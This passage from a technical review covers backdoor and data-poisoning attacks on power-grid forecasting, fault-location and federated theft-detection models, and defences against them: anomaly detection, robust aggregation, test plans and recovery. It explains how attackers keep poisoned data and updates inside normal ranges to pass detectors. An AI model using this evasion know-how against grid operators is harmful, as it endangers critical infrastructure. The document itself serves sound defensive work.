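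The attacker also has more access than the term "black-box" implies. The researchers use the term because the attacker does not know the model's design or settings, but their procedure trains the forecaster and the trigger generator in turn, with a loss function that rewards the false forecast. A utility that trained its own model on the poisoned data would use an ordinary loss function, which might weaken the backdoor. The procedure better fits a dishonest or compromised forecasting vendor, and the researchers do assume that independent vendors manage the data streams or models.

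GridTroj's data are hard to recognize as false. Chen and colleagues tried two anomaly detectors on them, which had AUCs of 0.504 and 0.505. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false sample a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The same detectors did better on BackTime, with AUCs of 0.660 and 0.728.

Chen and colleagues write that they are the first to identify the backdoor threat in power-system operation. But Bai and colleagues had already planted backdoors in a grid fault locator in 2022 and made a similar claim for power systems in general. *Mind the Intention* does not cite Bai and colleagues' work. The narrower claim, that this is the first backdoor aimed at the whole chain from forecast to operating decision, is easier to defend, although Chen and colleagues credit an earlier study of inertia forecasting with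 the first poisoning designed to raise operating costs. That study, however, used linear regression and no trigger generator.

### Screening the training data

Physical-consistency checks are the easiest to apply. Solar output at night, output above a plant's capacity, or wind power that does not match the wind speed all deserve investigation. Chen and colleagues ran such checks on their simulated data and report, without giving counts, that BackTime and BadTime could produce detectable violations, while GridTroj produced almost none. The fault-location triggers are also designed to satisfy physical laws, so passing these checks is weak evidence that a history is clean.

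General anomaly detectors have had mixed results. On the transformer data, Lin and colleagues found that two detectors did little better than chance against BackTime, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.53. Xiang and colleagues later used the same two kinds of detector on three transformer datasets and obtained AUCs of 0.60 to 0.80 for BackTime, but mostly close to 0.5 for their own triggers. As a control, they also shifted some readings by three standard deviations, and the detectors flagged these much more often. Such a control shows whether a detector works on the data at all.

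In activation clustering, an analyst runs all the training examples with one label through the network, records the values in a late layer, and sorts them into two groups. Genuine faults at location 1 should produce similar values. Poisoned examples may form a separate group, because the network recognizes them by the trigger. The method should suit fault locators, but at 10% poisoning the false examples would outnumber the genuine ones with that label, so discarding the smaller group would remove the genuine examples. Forecasting models have no labels, so an analyst would first have to group the examples in some other way, such as by the size of the output. The grid and forecasting studies in this section did not try activation clustering.

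Spectral signatures use the same layer values but look for an unusual direction instead of separate groups. If hᵢ contains the values for example i, h̄ is their average and v is the direction in which they vary most, the score is

sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

The analyst removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method and 12 other defences to forecasting. On traffic data poisoned by BackTime, the method increased the average distance between the triggered forecasts and the attacker's pattern only from 14.2 to 15.2. A successful defence should increase this distance much more. The error on clean inputs rose from 17.6 to 18.7.

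Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failure to dilution. A training example contains many series, and the attacker usually changes only some of them, so the genuine series dominate the example's score. Their defence, TimeGuard, therefore scores each series separately and trains first on the parts that look most reliable. It increased the distance to 39.3. On transformer data, it increased the distance only from 0.81 to 1.44, about the same as an older method that needs a set of clean data. The error on clean inputs rose by 14%, although the paper's abstract puts the loss within 5%.

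SafeTime, the method of Obioma and colleagues, follows from their rule that the false outputs must share something for the model to learn. It works in four steps:

1. It finds movements in each series that are unusual for the time of day.
2. It checks whether their shapes recur more often than shapes at the same time on other days.
3. It confirms suspicious series by removing the part of their behaviour that other series explain.
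4. It replaces the outputs of those series in the training examples with estimates from the unsuspected series, and leaves the inputs as they are.

The fourth step breaks the link between the trigger and the false output without finding the trigger. On 321 series of electricity consumption, SafeTime identified 99% of those that BackTime had attacked. After retraining, BackTime's success rate fell from 85% to 2%. The analysis took about 13 minutes on one processor core and needed no clean data.

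SafeTime has two weaknesses that matter for small utilities. When an informed attacker poisoned 96 electricity series, it missed one. When the attacker then restored the other 95 and poisoned only that one, almost the whole backdoor survived the defence. The method also needs enough related series to estimate the true values. On a clean weather dataset with only 21 series, it wrongly flagged eight, and the forecast error rose by 4.4%.

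### Testing and repairing the trained model

Trigger reconstruction searches for the smallest input pattern that pushes many different inputs towards the same answer. For the fault locator, the analyst would run the search once for each of the 87 possible answers. If one answer needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it may be the attacker's target. A forecasting model has no fixed list of answers to check, and the attacker can choose any curve, so the analyst has to search for the pattern and the false forecast together.

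The European Space Agency and its partners ran a public contest on this problem. According to *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), related contests had not covered time series or the quality of the reconstructed trigger. More than 200 teams tried to identify triggers hidden in models that forecast spacecraft measurements, as Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*. Spacecraft telemetry resembles grid telemetry in some ways, but success in the contest would not show that the same search works on a load or solar forecaster. When Nguyen and colleagues adapted a defence based on trigger synthesis, it had almost no effect on BackTime, again because the attacker had poisoned only some of the series.

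Pruning removes parts of the network that are inactive on clean inputs, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data to remove the backdoor, and fine-pruning does both. Xiang and colleagues tested all three on BadTime. Their removal rate ranges from 0%, when the backdoor is intact, to 100%, when the triggered forecast is as far from the attacker's pattern as a clean model's forecast. The columns show the defender's clean data as a share of the training data.

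| Data | Method | Removal with 5% | Removal with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, hourly | Pruning | 34% | 34% |
| Transformer, hourly | Fine-tuning | 52% | 89% |
| Transformer, hourly | Fine-pruning | 68% | 96% |
| Transformer, 15-minute | Pruning | 28% | 28% |
| Transformer, 15-minute | Fine-tuning | 18% | 86% |
| Transformer, 15-minute | Fine-pruning | 54% | 98% |
| Weather | Pruning | 13% | 12% |
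| Weather | Fine-tuning | 20% | 95% |
| Weather | Fine-pruning | 21% | 62% |

A utility with that much clean data could probably train a new model instead. Under all three methods, the error on clean inputs stayed close to that of a clean model, so that error did not show whether the repair had worked.

The remaining test compares the suspect model with one trained on separate data. The two would disagree on triggered inputs unless an attacker had planted the same backdoor in both. Obioma and colleagues did not test this as a defence, but their results show its value. On the electricity data, models poisoned by BackTime had an average error of 611 on clean inputs, compared with 369 for models trained on clean data. An analyst who saw only the 611 might blame a difficult dataset. Here the comparison would reveal a problem even without the trigger, but the small losses in performance on clean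 inputs in the fault-detection study and BadTime show that it often will not. No published study appears to have used such a comparison to find a backdoor in a working grid model.

### A test plan for one solar forecaster

Suppose a utility wants to test a forecaster for a 50 MW solar plant. The model predicts the next day's output every 15 minutes from the previous day's output, sunlight, temperature and wind speed. The utility trained it on three years of data from the historian. The utility also has the plant's settlement-meter readings and satellite estimates of sunlight, which did not come through the historian.

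The analyst starts with the recorded outputs, because a backdoor cannot form unless some of them are false. Comparing all 105,120 values with the settlement meter should expose an attack made through the historian, whatever its trigger looks like. The analyst then applies the physical checks and looks for output curves that recur with nearly the same shape at odd times. Lin and colleagues found that a backdoor forms most easily at times that a clean model forecasts badly, so the analyst should examine those times most closely. A single plant provides too few series for SafeTime, but the utility could include neighbouring plants.

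Next, the analyst trains five reference models of the same design on the settlement-meter and satellite data. They should differ only in their random starting values, so that comparing them shows how much ordinary models disagree. The analyst then compares their errors with the suspect model's by hour, season and weather.

The plan also needs a control. On an isolated copy of the data, the analyst plants a harmless test trigger, trains a model and checks that the trigger works. The analyst repeats this with different poisoning rates and kinds of trigger, then deletes the models after testing. If the tests cannot find a planted trigger, their failure to find one in the suspect model is weak evidence that the model is clean.

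The trigger search comes last because it takes the most computing time. The program looks for one physically plausible change to a few hours of inputs that shifts the forecast on 200 different days. It should search for overestimates and underestimates separately, with the same time limit for every model. Using one pattern for all the days helps to separate a backdoor from ordinary sensitivity to a change tailored to one day. The results might look like this:

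| Model | Largest average shift found |
|---|---|
| Five reference models | 2.1 to 3.4 MW |
| Control with a planted trigger | 12.5 MW |
| Suspect model, first possible result | 14.0 MW |
| Suspect model, second possible result | 3.0 MW |

If the suspect model shows a shift of 14.0 MW, the analyst should search the training history for the pattern and check the outputs that follow it. If the shift is 3.0 MW, the suspect model behaves like the reference models, but the search has ruled out only triggers similar to the planted ones. If the control had also shown just 3 MW, the search would have been too weak to support any conclusion.

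To look for an attack like GridTroj, the analyst should use the utility's scheduling software to run the search again with operating cost as the goal. Even a shift of 4 MW just before the evening peak could leave the batteries short of charge.

If the tests find a trigger, the utility should replace the model with one trained on the separate data. If those data are too limited, it can instead fine-tune both the suspect model and the control, whose trigger it knows, in the same way. If the control's trigger still works afterwards, the utility should assume that the attacker's might too.

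Even a model that passes should run beside one of the reference models for a while, on the same live inputs. A trigger would shift the suspect model's forecast much more than the reference model's. If the two forecasts differ by more than they did in testing, the operator can use the reference forecast until someone has examined the inputs.

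## Training jointly with other utilities, buildings or meters

A utility that joins a federated learning scheme cannot inspect most of the training data, because the other participants send the aggregator only model updates. The utility can check its own meters, weather feeds and edit logs, but any other participant can still poison the joint model by training on false records or sending a false update.

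### Federated averaging

The usual method, federated averaging, repeats the same round many times:

1. The aggregator sends the current model to all participants, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own records for a fixed number of passes, called local epochs.
3. Each participant sends back its new parameters, or the change from the old ones.
4. The aggregator averages what it receives and uses the result as the next model.

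The average often gives more weight to participants with more data:

w = Σ nₖwₖ / Σ nₖ

Here wₖ stands for the parameters from participant k and nₖ for its number of records. If the aggregator accepts each reported nₖ without checking it, a participant with 1,000 records that reports 9,000 gets nine times the weight.

Utilities consider this method mainly for privacy. Detailed meter readings can show when people are at home and which appliances they own, and owners of small solar plants may not want to share operating data, as Zhang and colleagues explain. Several utilities could also train a theft detector on data from all their customers without exchanging readings.

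Researchers disagree about whether joint training is safer. Agah and colleagues argue that joint training gives each participant less influence over the model but gives an attacker more places to attack. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) reports that attacks harmed a federated detector more than a centrally trained one.

There is little evidence that joint training is used outside experiments. Zhang and colleagues describe a significant gap between research on federated learning and its practical application in smart grids. The experiments described below used stored data to simulate the participants, so they do not show how well a scheme works when meters lose their connection or miss a software update. Data traffic could also be an obstacle. In *Rethinking Federated Learning* (2024), Manzoor, Shabiar and colleagues used a forecasting network of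 38 kilobytes, but 1,000 rounds of training required 76 megabytes of traffic per participant. For 10,000 meters, that would be 760 gigabytes.

### A few utilities or thousands of meters

The risks depend on who takes part:

| | Five utilities | 10,000 household meters |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of each, with equal weights | 20% | 0.01% |
| Identity | Known organisations under contract | Devices that identify themselves with stored keys |
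| Likely route to a large influence | Breaking into one training server | A firmware flaw in many meters, or invented meters |
| What one update could reveal | Patterns across many customers | One household's habits |

Having many participants gives little protection if the aggregator accepts updates of any size. Suppose every honest participant sends an update that would raise a parameter by 0.10, and one attacker wants the average change to be zero. The attacker has to send −0.40 if it controls one of five utilities and −999.9 if it controls one of 10,000 meters, but the larger update is no harder to send.

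When clipping limits the size of each update, one attacker has less influence if there are more participants. With a limit of 0.20 in either direction, one attacker can lower the average from 0.10 to 0.04 among five utilities, but only to 0.09997 among 10,000 meters. A flaw that gave the attacker control of 3,000 of those meters would still lower it to 0.01. An attacker might also register many fake meters, known as a Sybil attack. Identities are much easier to check among five utilities.

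### One round with ten participants

Suppose nine participants send an update of 0.10 for one parameter and the tenth sends −5.0. The mean is −0.41, so the joint model moves in the wrong direction. The median is still 0.10, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest updates and averages the other eight.

The attacker can instead send −0.10, which would fall within the normal range if honest updates usually vary by a few tenths. The mean then falls only to 0.08. If the nine honest updates are identical, the median and the trimmed mean are still 0.10. But honest participants have different data, so their updates differ. The right-hand columns of the table use honest updates of −0.20, −0.10, 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, which also average 0.10.

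| Tenth update | Mean, honest alike | Median, honest alike | Trimmed mean, honest alike | Mean, honest varied | Median, honest varied | Trimmed mean, honest varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5.0 | −0.41 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.41 | 0.075 | 0.063 |
| −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

When honest updates vary, the median and the trimmed mean still block the extreme update, but they don't protect against the modest one, because the false −0.10 is identical to one of the honest updates. An attacker who sends it every round can shift the model a little each time, although the honest participants will partly correct the shift when they next train.

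The aggregator calculates a separate median or trimmed mean for each of a real model's thousands of parameters. Zhang and Sikdar point out in *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2025) that an attacker can therefore keep every parameter within the normal range while coordinating many small changes that do harm together.

### Poisoned data in 20 Australian buildings

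The most detailed study of joint energy forecasting is *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (2026), by Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues. They trained models on half-hourly data from 20 buildings in New South Wales to forecast load, solar output and the difference between the two. The buildings trained in randomly chosen pairs, and one building in each pair poisoned its own energy data.

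The attacker altered the data either at random or with a generator, a small neural network that learns which changes most increase a forecaster's error. To train the generator, the attacker needs a substitute forecaster, which the researchers trained on clean data from a building. The table shows how much RMSE rose for the honest buildings under the largest alterations.

| Forecast | Random alterations | Learned alterations |
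|---|---|---|
| Load | +20% | +46% |
| Solar output | +41% | +131% |
| Load minus solar output | +27% | +27% |

The attack increased errors most in solar forecasts, possibly because solar output follows a similar pattern at every building, so a change that causes errors in one model also causes them in the others. A network that combines several small specialist networks was less affected than an ordinary one. The learned alterations raised its solar error by 109%, compared with 152% for the ordinary network.

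With one attacker in every cluster of two, attackers control half the buildings, which is an extreme case. The alterations were also very large, up to 0.9 on normalised data. If the researchers scaled the data from 0 to 1, such a change could turn zero solar output at midnight into almost full output, which a simple physical check would catch. With a limit of 0.3, the learned alterations still raised the solar error by 41% and the load error by 20%.

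In a second experiment, the attackers altered only the data from 10:30 to 12:30. In that window, the honest buildings' solar error rose by up to 48%. Sievers and colleagues call this a backdoor triggered by the time of day. But this trigger appears in the input every day, so the attacker doesn't have to insert anything into the live data, and a utility could find the problem by comparing errors hour by hour. The solar error also rose by 25% outside the window, which makes the attack easier to notice.

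Two of the paper's statements about this experiment are wrong. It describes learned alterations as consistently more effective than random ones, but in the window they raised the load error by 9%, compared with 14% for random ones. Its range of load errors for individual buildings also starts at 0.124, which is above the average of 0.084. The range is the same as in the first experiment, so it is probably a copying error.

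### False updates

An attacker who controls a participant's software can falsify its update directly. Sievers and colleagues summarize an early example, *Poisoning attacks against federated learning in load forecasting of smart energy* (2022). In it, Qureshi and colleagues found that simple methods, such as reversing the sign of an update or adding noise to it, could greatly reduce the accuracy of a joint load forecaster. Their defence, spectral clustering, groups updates by similarity and made the forecaster much more robust.

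Another defence gives every participant one vote. In *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (2022), Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues had participants send only the sign of each change, plus or minus. In the ten-participant round, an update of −5.0 counts as one minus against nine pluses. Voting works best when honest participants are similar and usually vote the same way. Real households can differ greatly, which would make close votes more common and give attackers more influence.

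Manzoor and colleagues studied whether more local training can limit the damage. They divided hourly load data from one American region among ten participants, one of which reversed the sign of some of its model's parameters in every round. Each participant trained for about 1,000 epochs in total, but the number of rounds varied.

| Local epochs per round | Rounds | Average MAPE under attack |
|---|---|---|
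| 1 | 1,000 | 92.3% |
| 2 | 500 | 68.1% |
| 5 | 200 | 22.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 4.3% |

The figure fell from 92.3% to 4.3%, which is still three times the 1.4% that the researchers measured without an attack. They attribute the drop to fewer rounds, which give the attacker fewer chances to interfere, and to more local training, which gradually reduces the effect of the false parameters on each honest participant's model.

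Their results support only the second explanation. In an earlier test with 100 rounds and apparently two local epochs, the attack raised the MAPE to 92.2%. With ten local epochs and the same number of rounds, the MAPE was 4.3%, so the improvement must have come from local training. With two local epochs, increasing the rounds from 100 to 500 lowered the MAPE to 68.1%, even though the attacker had five times as many chances. These results therefore give a utility no reason to expect protection just from holding fewer rounds.

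Participants can also train together without a central aggregator by exchanging updates with their neighbours in a network. In *Robustness Against Data Integrity Attacks in Decentralized Federated Load Forecasting* (2024), Shabbir, Manzoor and colleagues compared the two arrangements under attack on three American load series. The MAPE was 6.07%, 18.49% and 10.19% with an aggregator, and 0.48%, 4.29% and 0.70% without one. The 0.70% is for the same region that Manzoor and colleagues used in their experiment, and it is half the error they measured with an aggregator and no attack. The two experiments must therefore differ in more than the attack, so their error figures are not comparable. An average over all participants could also hide serious damage to the attacker's immediate neighbours.

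In *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning for Residential Short-Term Load Forecasting* (2024), Dong, Wang and colleagues propose a network whose connections change at random, so that a different set of participants trains together each round. They argue that this stops the effect of poisoning from building up over many rounds. But random selection does not reduce the attackers' average influence. If 10% of participants are attackers and each round uses five participants, about 41% of rounds include at least one attacker, and attackers have at least 20% of the influence in those rounds.

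### Defences when honest customers differ greatly

Defences that look for unusual updates can flag an unusual customer as an attacker. Suppose ten honest homes jointly train a load forecaster. For one parameter that affects midday demand, the seven homes without solar panels send an update of 0.10 and the three with panels send −0.40. Such a defence could flag the three homes with panels as attackers.

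| Method | Change for homes without panels | Change for homes with panels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping three at each end | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Krum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Separate clusters | 0.10 | −0.40 |

The mean of the updates suits neither the homes with solar panels nor the majority without them. Krum selects the update with the smallest total distance to its nearest neighbours, so it picks one from the majority. The median and the trimmed mean also ignore the homes with panels, as would a vote on signs, even though nobody has attacked the model.

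Separate clusters suit both groups, but each cluster is easier to attack. A single attacker among the homes with panels would be one of four participants instead of one of eleven. If the aggregator forms the clusters from the participants' own data or updates, an attacker can also imitate the group they want to join.

Validation weighting tests each participant's model on a trusted set of data and gives less weight to those that forecast it poorly. If the set contains only homes without solar panels, the method will mistake honest homes with panels for attackers. The set also has to be independent. Sievers and colleagues describe a trusted set, but their experiment based the weights on "local validation loss". If participants calculate that loss themselves, an attacker can report a false one.

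With local retraining, each participant trains the finished joint model further on its own data, which helps unusual customers and undoes some of the poisoning. Sievers and colleagues compared these defences in a separate set of runs. The table shows the honest buildings' errors under the learned alterations, relative to an unpoisoned joint model with none of these defences.

| Defence | Load, all day | Solar, all day | Load, attacked window | Solar, attacked window |
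|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +46% | +131% | +10% | +45% |
| Clusters of five | +1% | +35% | −4% | +14% |
| Validation weighting | +4% | +2% | +13% | +10% |
| Local retraining | −11% | −2% | −4% | −0.4% |
| All three | −17% | +1% | −12% | +1% |

Validation weighting worked well against learned alterations of the whole day but poorly in the two-hour window, probably because an average over the whole validation set hides errors in a few hours. It also did poorly against random alterations, which left all-day errors 17% higher for both load and solar.

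Much of the improvement with larger clusters may simply come from a lower poisoning rate. If each cluster has one attacker, increasing the cluster size from two to five cuts the number of attackers from ten to four.

The comparison in which local retraining looks best is biased towards it, because the unpoisoned joint model was not retrained and would probably have improved too. After retraining, the load error was almost the same whether the attacker had used random or learned alterations, so the joint model may have contributed little to the final forecast. The paper does not compare these results with those of a model that each building trains entirely alone. A building would have no reason to train jointly if such a model were just as accurate.

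An aggregator can also judge updates by their overall size. Zhang and Sikdar propose dropping the largest and the smallest update and averaging the rest. In the ten-participant round, this rule would remove the −5.0, but it could not distinguish −0.10 from 0.10 because they are the same size. The researchers then designed an attack on their own rule, intended to make the joint model mistake one kind of power-quality disturbance for another. The attacker trains a false model with parameters similar in size to those of honest models, so that it is more likely to pass the filter. Zhang and Sikdar report that the attack succeeded more often than earlier ones, especially with few compromised participants, and left the accuracy on other disturbances intact.

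There is still little evidence on dissimilar customers. Manzoor and colleagues divided a single region's load among their participants, and Sievers and colleagues acknowledge that their buildings were structurally similar. Mostafanezhad, Mohammadi and colleagues address the problem in *Personalized poison attack tolerant federated learning for residential load forecasting* by combining a personal model for each household with a defence based on the distance between models. They report a 16% improvement over federated averaging at a 16% higher cost. Personal models would help dissimilar households even without an attack, so a utility should ask for results both with and without attackers.

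### Hidden updates and the need to inspect them

A participant's update can reveal the data it trained on. Dong and colleagues show that an attacker who obtains a participant's gradients can reconstruct its load data after only ten iterations. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the aggregator only the sum of the updates.

One way to do this is with random masks that cancel out. Suppose participants A, B and C agree on a secret number for each pair: 52 for A and B, 38 for A and C, and 71 for B and C. One member of each pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

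| Participant | True update | Total mask | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −52 + 38 = −14 | −13.9 |
| B | 0.10 | 52 − 71 = −19 | −18.9 |
| C | −5.00 | −38 + 71 = 33 | 28.0 |
| Sum | −4.80 | 0 | −4.8 |

The aggregator gets the correct sum of −4.8 but cannot tell that C caused it. A median of the numbers sent would be meaningless. Secure aggregation normally rules out Krum and validation weighting too, because they need the individual updates. Local retraining still works because the participant does it on its own computer after aggregation.

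The conflict is partly about how much the servers must communicate. In the version that Dong and colleagues use, each participant splits its update into secret shares and sends them to at least three servers. Organisations with conflicting interests should run these servers. The servers can add up the hidden updates with little communication, but they would have to exchange many more messages to compare them, as a median requires. Each sum must contain more than two updates, because with only two, either participant could subtract its own and learn the other's.

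Secure aggregation also helps against poisoning. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers usually cannot see the honest updates from the same round, which makes it harder to craft a false update that resembles them.

The aggregator could also inspect the sums of small groups. With 100 participants in ten groups of ten, one attacker who sends −5.0 would lower their group's mean to −0.41. The other nine group means would stay at 0.10, and so would the median of all ten. But ten attackers, only 10% of the participants, could spoil every mean if each were in a different group.

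### An encrypted theft detector

Srewa, Winfree and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attack Mitigation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning-based Energy Theft Detection*, try to keep the updates secret and still filter them. Their participants are detection nodes, typically run by different utilities. Each node scales its update to a standard length, adds masks that cancel out, and encrypts the result. The aggregator can then calculate one score for each node without seeing its update:

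score = ⟨w, g⟩ / (‖w‖ ‖g‖)

Each node's score is the cosine similarity between the joint model's current parameters w and the node's update g. The score depends on the direction of the update but not on its size. The aggregator removes nodes with suspicious scores and adds up the remaining updates. The scheme needs a single aggregator and a trusted organisation to hand out the keys at the start, whereas earlier schemes needed two servers that would not collude.

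The researchers divided daily load curves from 300 Irish customers among 30 nodes. They added the same set of simulated thefts, falsely labelled as honest use, to between 10% and 50% of the nodes. False labels can poison a single utility's detector in much the same way.

| Poisoned nodes | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| 30% | 91.1% | 92.5% |
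| 50% | 89.0% | 91.9% |

The paper's text gives the accuracy with the filter at 50% poisoning as 93.4%, but the results table gives 91.9%. Accuracy matters less here than the share of planted thefts that the detector classifies as honest. In the paper's graphs, that share stays fairly low without the filter while up to 30% of the nodes are poisoned, then rises steeply from 40%. With the filter, it stays low throughout. Without the filter, overall accuracy falls by only about four percentage points between 10% and 50% poisoning, so a utility that monitored only accuracy might miss the attack.

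The published filtering rule cannot work as written. It removes every node whose score is above the average, asks the remaining nodes to send their updates again, and repeats the test until no score is above the average. But at least one score is always above the average unless all the scores are equal. With scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the rule would remove two nodes in the first test and another in the second. The aggregator could then read the one remaining node's update, which defeats the purpose of the encryption. The researchers presumably stopped earlier in their experiments, but the paper does not say when they stopped or explain why a high score should indicate poisoning.

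The scheme also assumes that every node follows the procedure and that only the nodes' training data may be false. A node with altered software could skip the scaling step and send a much larger update. The scheme therefore suits a utility with unreliable theft labels better than one with an intruder on its training server.

### Conditions for joining

A utility should train jointly only if the joint model forecasts or detects better than a model trained on the utility's data alone. It should compare the two on trusted local records, with separate results for the hottest and coldest days and for unusual groups, such as homes with solar panels. It should also test the joint model after local retraining, since it would probably use that version. A small gain may not justify the added risk. A utility that does join should keep its own model up to date for comparison.

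The agreement should limit each participant's influence. Weights should depend on verified record counts, with a cap for each organisation. Without a cap, a utility with 60% of the customers in a group of five utilities would have most of the weight. The aggregator should also clip every update. In a scheme with thousands of meters, the organiser should count how many share a manufacturer or firmware version, because one flaw could affect them all. Manzoor and colleagues cite a guide by the engineering association IEEE that calls payments to data owners vital, but paying by the number of records would give participants a reason to invent some.

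Whether the aggregator should see individual updates depends on the participants. An update from a whole utility reflects many customers, so a small group of utilities can reasonably let an independent aggregator inspect each update under a confidentiality agreement. Household meters need secure aggregation, which shows the aggregator only the sum of many updates. Every sum must include a minimum number of updates, and a meter's owner must not be able to switch off clipping.

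Before real training starts, the organiser should rehearse an attack on an isolated copy of the system. Some simulated attackers should send extreme updates, some should send modest ones, and others should follow the training procedure but use poisoned data. The honest participants in the rehearsal should differ from one another as much as the real ones do. Each utility should then check its own results, because a defence that protects the average participant may still fail an unusual one. The utility should also test the finished model for hidden triggers, as it would a vendor's model.

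Every participant should keep a record of where its training data came from and let an auditor examine it. The aggregator should keep a signed copy of the joint model after each round, with a list of who took part. Under secure aggregation, the aggregator never sees individual updates and so cannot store them. If a participant is later found to have been compromised, the group may therefore have to return to the last model from before that participant joined and repeat every round since.

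## Approving a retrained model and recovering from a poisoned one

A utility can reject a retrained model before operators rely on it. It decides by comparing the new model, called the candidate, with the one in service. If a poisoned model is already in service, the utility has to replace it, find the false records and retrain on corrected data.

### A reference set outside the attacker's reach

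A simple way to test a candidate model is to compare its forecasts with historical data held back from training. This fails if the held-back data is poisoned too, because the test then favours the poisoned model. If someone has lowered every stored evening load by 3%, a true load of 10,000 MW is recorded as 9,700 MW. A model that has learned the bias forecasts 9,700 MW and appears to have no error, while a sound model forecasts 10,000 MW and appears to be 3% too high.

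A protected reference set avoids this. It contains days whose loads the utility has confirmed with independent measurements, such as settlement meter readings, and neither the data engineers nor the training program can change it. It should include the hottest and coldest days and cover every region. Analysts should use it only for the final decision, because a model they repeatedly adjust to score well on it will eventually fit the peculiarities of those days.

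A reference set also becomes outdated as demand changes. Suppose the load on a 30 °C evening was 10,000 MW in 2023, and electric cars have since raised the load on such evenings to 10,400 MW. A forecasting model with no input for the year or for recent loads should now predict 10,400 MW, which looks 4% too high on the 2023 data. A model poisoned to forecast 4% too low would look almost perfect on the same data. The utility should therefore add newly verified days to the set each season and report the results for each year separately.

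The test itself needs checking on cases with known answers. *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) includes such controls. When the data were identical, the measured change was zero in all 400 combinations of model and random seed. A utility can also train a model on a copy of the data with a known bias and check that the release test rejects the model.

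### A better average with low evening forecasts

In this invented case, a utility tests a candidate on one verified year. Negative signed errors mean that forecasts are too low.

| Hours tested | MAPE, current model | MAPE, candidate | Average signed error, current model | Average signed error, candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hours | 3.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | −0.4% |
| 20 hours outside the evening peak | 3.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | +0.1% |
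| Evening peak, 17:00 to 21:00 | 3.0% | 2.9% | +0.1% | −2.8% |
| Evening peak on the ten hottest days | 3.4% | 4.6% | −0.3% | −4.6% |

The problem shows up in the candidate's signed error but not in an hourly breakdown of its MAPE, which is lower than the current model's over the whole year and even in the evening peak. The current model's evening errors fall on both sides of zero and cancel, while almost all of the candidate's are negative. At a peak of 10,000 MW, the candidate's forecasts are 280 MW too low on average, and 460 MW too low on the hottest days.

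Breaking the result down by region can show where to look. If the utility has four equal-sized zones and the forecasts for only one are biased, that zone's evening forecasts are about 11% too low.

The utility should choose the most important groups before it sees the results. With 24 hours, four zones and four seasons, there are 384 groups, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 19 of them by chance.

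### A trial run without control

If the candidate passes, it can run beside the current model on live data while operators continue to use the current forecast. Suppose an unbiased model's evening errors have a standard deviation of 3.8%. Its average error over 30 evenings would have a standard error of about 0.7%, so an average of −2.8% would stand out, but a bias of 0.5% would be hard to detect. Errors on consecutive days tend to be similar, so a month of data is less informative than this calculation assumes.

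A trial in April is weak evidence of how the model will perform in August, so the reference set still has to cover extreme conditions. The analyst should also score the trial results against readings from an independent meter, in case the attacker still controls the usual data feed.

The trial should score the model's raw forecasts, because operators' adjustments can hide a bias. The *Day-Ahead Summer Report* (2025) from CAISO, California's grid operator, lists an adjustment of 4,226 MW for one evening hour with forecast demand of 40,142 MW. An adjustment that large could hide a forecast that was 3% too low.

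### Tracing the bias to its records

The most direct way to find the responsible records is to retrain the model without one source at a time. For the invented case, the results might be:

| Records left out | Evening bias on the reference set |
|---|---|
| None | −2.8% |
| Values recovered after communication failures | −2.7% |
| Values estimated by the gap-filling script | −2.6% |
| Values edited by hand | −0.3% |
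| Random values, as many as the hand-edited ones | −2.8% |

The last row shows that the improvement did not come simply from training on less data. Ye (2026), in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, used the same kind of control when removing whole years from the training data of stock-volatility models. In that study, all three models good enough for practical use forecast later years better without the 2020 data, although those data were genuine. An improvement is therefore a reason to check the hand-edited values against raw readings, but it does not prove that they are false.

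Influence functions estimate the effect of removing each record without retraining every time:

change in reference error when record i is removed ≈ gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on record i, which measures how that loss responds to small changes in the parameters. Similarly, g is the gradient of the error on the reference set, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, summed over the remaining records. A negative result means removing the record should reduce the error on the reference set.

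In the five-record history used earlier, the false 35 °C load and the genuine 30 °C load were equally far from the fitted line, but the false load has more influence on the 35 °C forecast. Removing it raises the forecast by 15.6 MW, to the correct 130 MW, while removing the genuine load lowers the forecast by 5.9 MW. A common shortcut calculates H from all the records, including the one to be removed. It would predict a rise of only 6.2 MW from removing the false load, because it underestimates the effect of removing the records with the most leverage.

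Xu and Teng (2023), in *Task-Aware Machine Unlearning and Its Application in Load Forecasting*, applied influence functions to hourly Texas loads. A record's influence on the forecast's MAPE had a correlation of −0.48 with its influence on generation cost, so removing a record that worsens the MAPE may raise costs. An analyst investigating expensive dispatch errors should rank records by their influence on generation cost.

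These estimates are less reliable for deep networks. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* (Li, Li and colleagues) found that even advanced influence functions could not reliably trace a poisoned prediction to the records that caused it. *TimeInf* (2024) adapts influence functions to time series, where one reading is an input for many later forecasts. The analyst should confirm the result of any of these methods by retraining the model without the suspect records.

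### Votes from models trained on separate data

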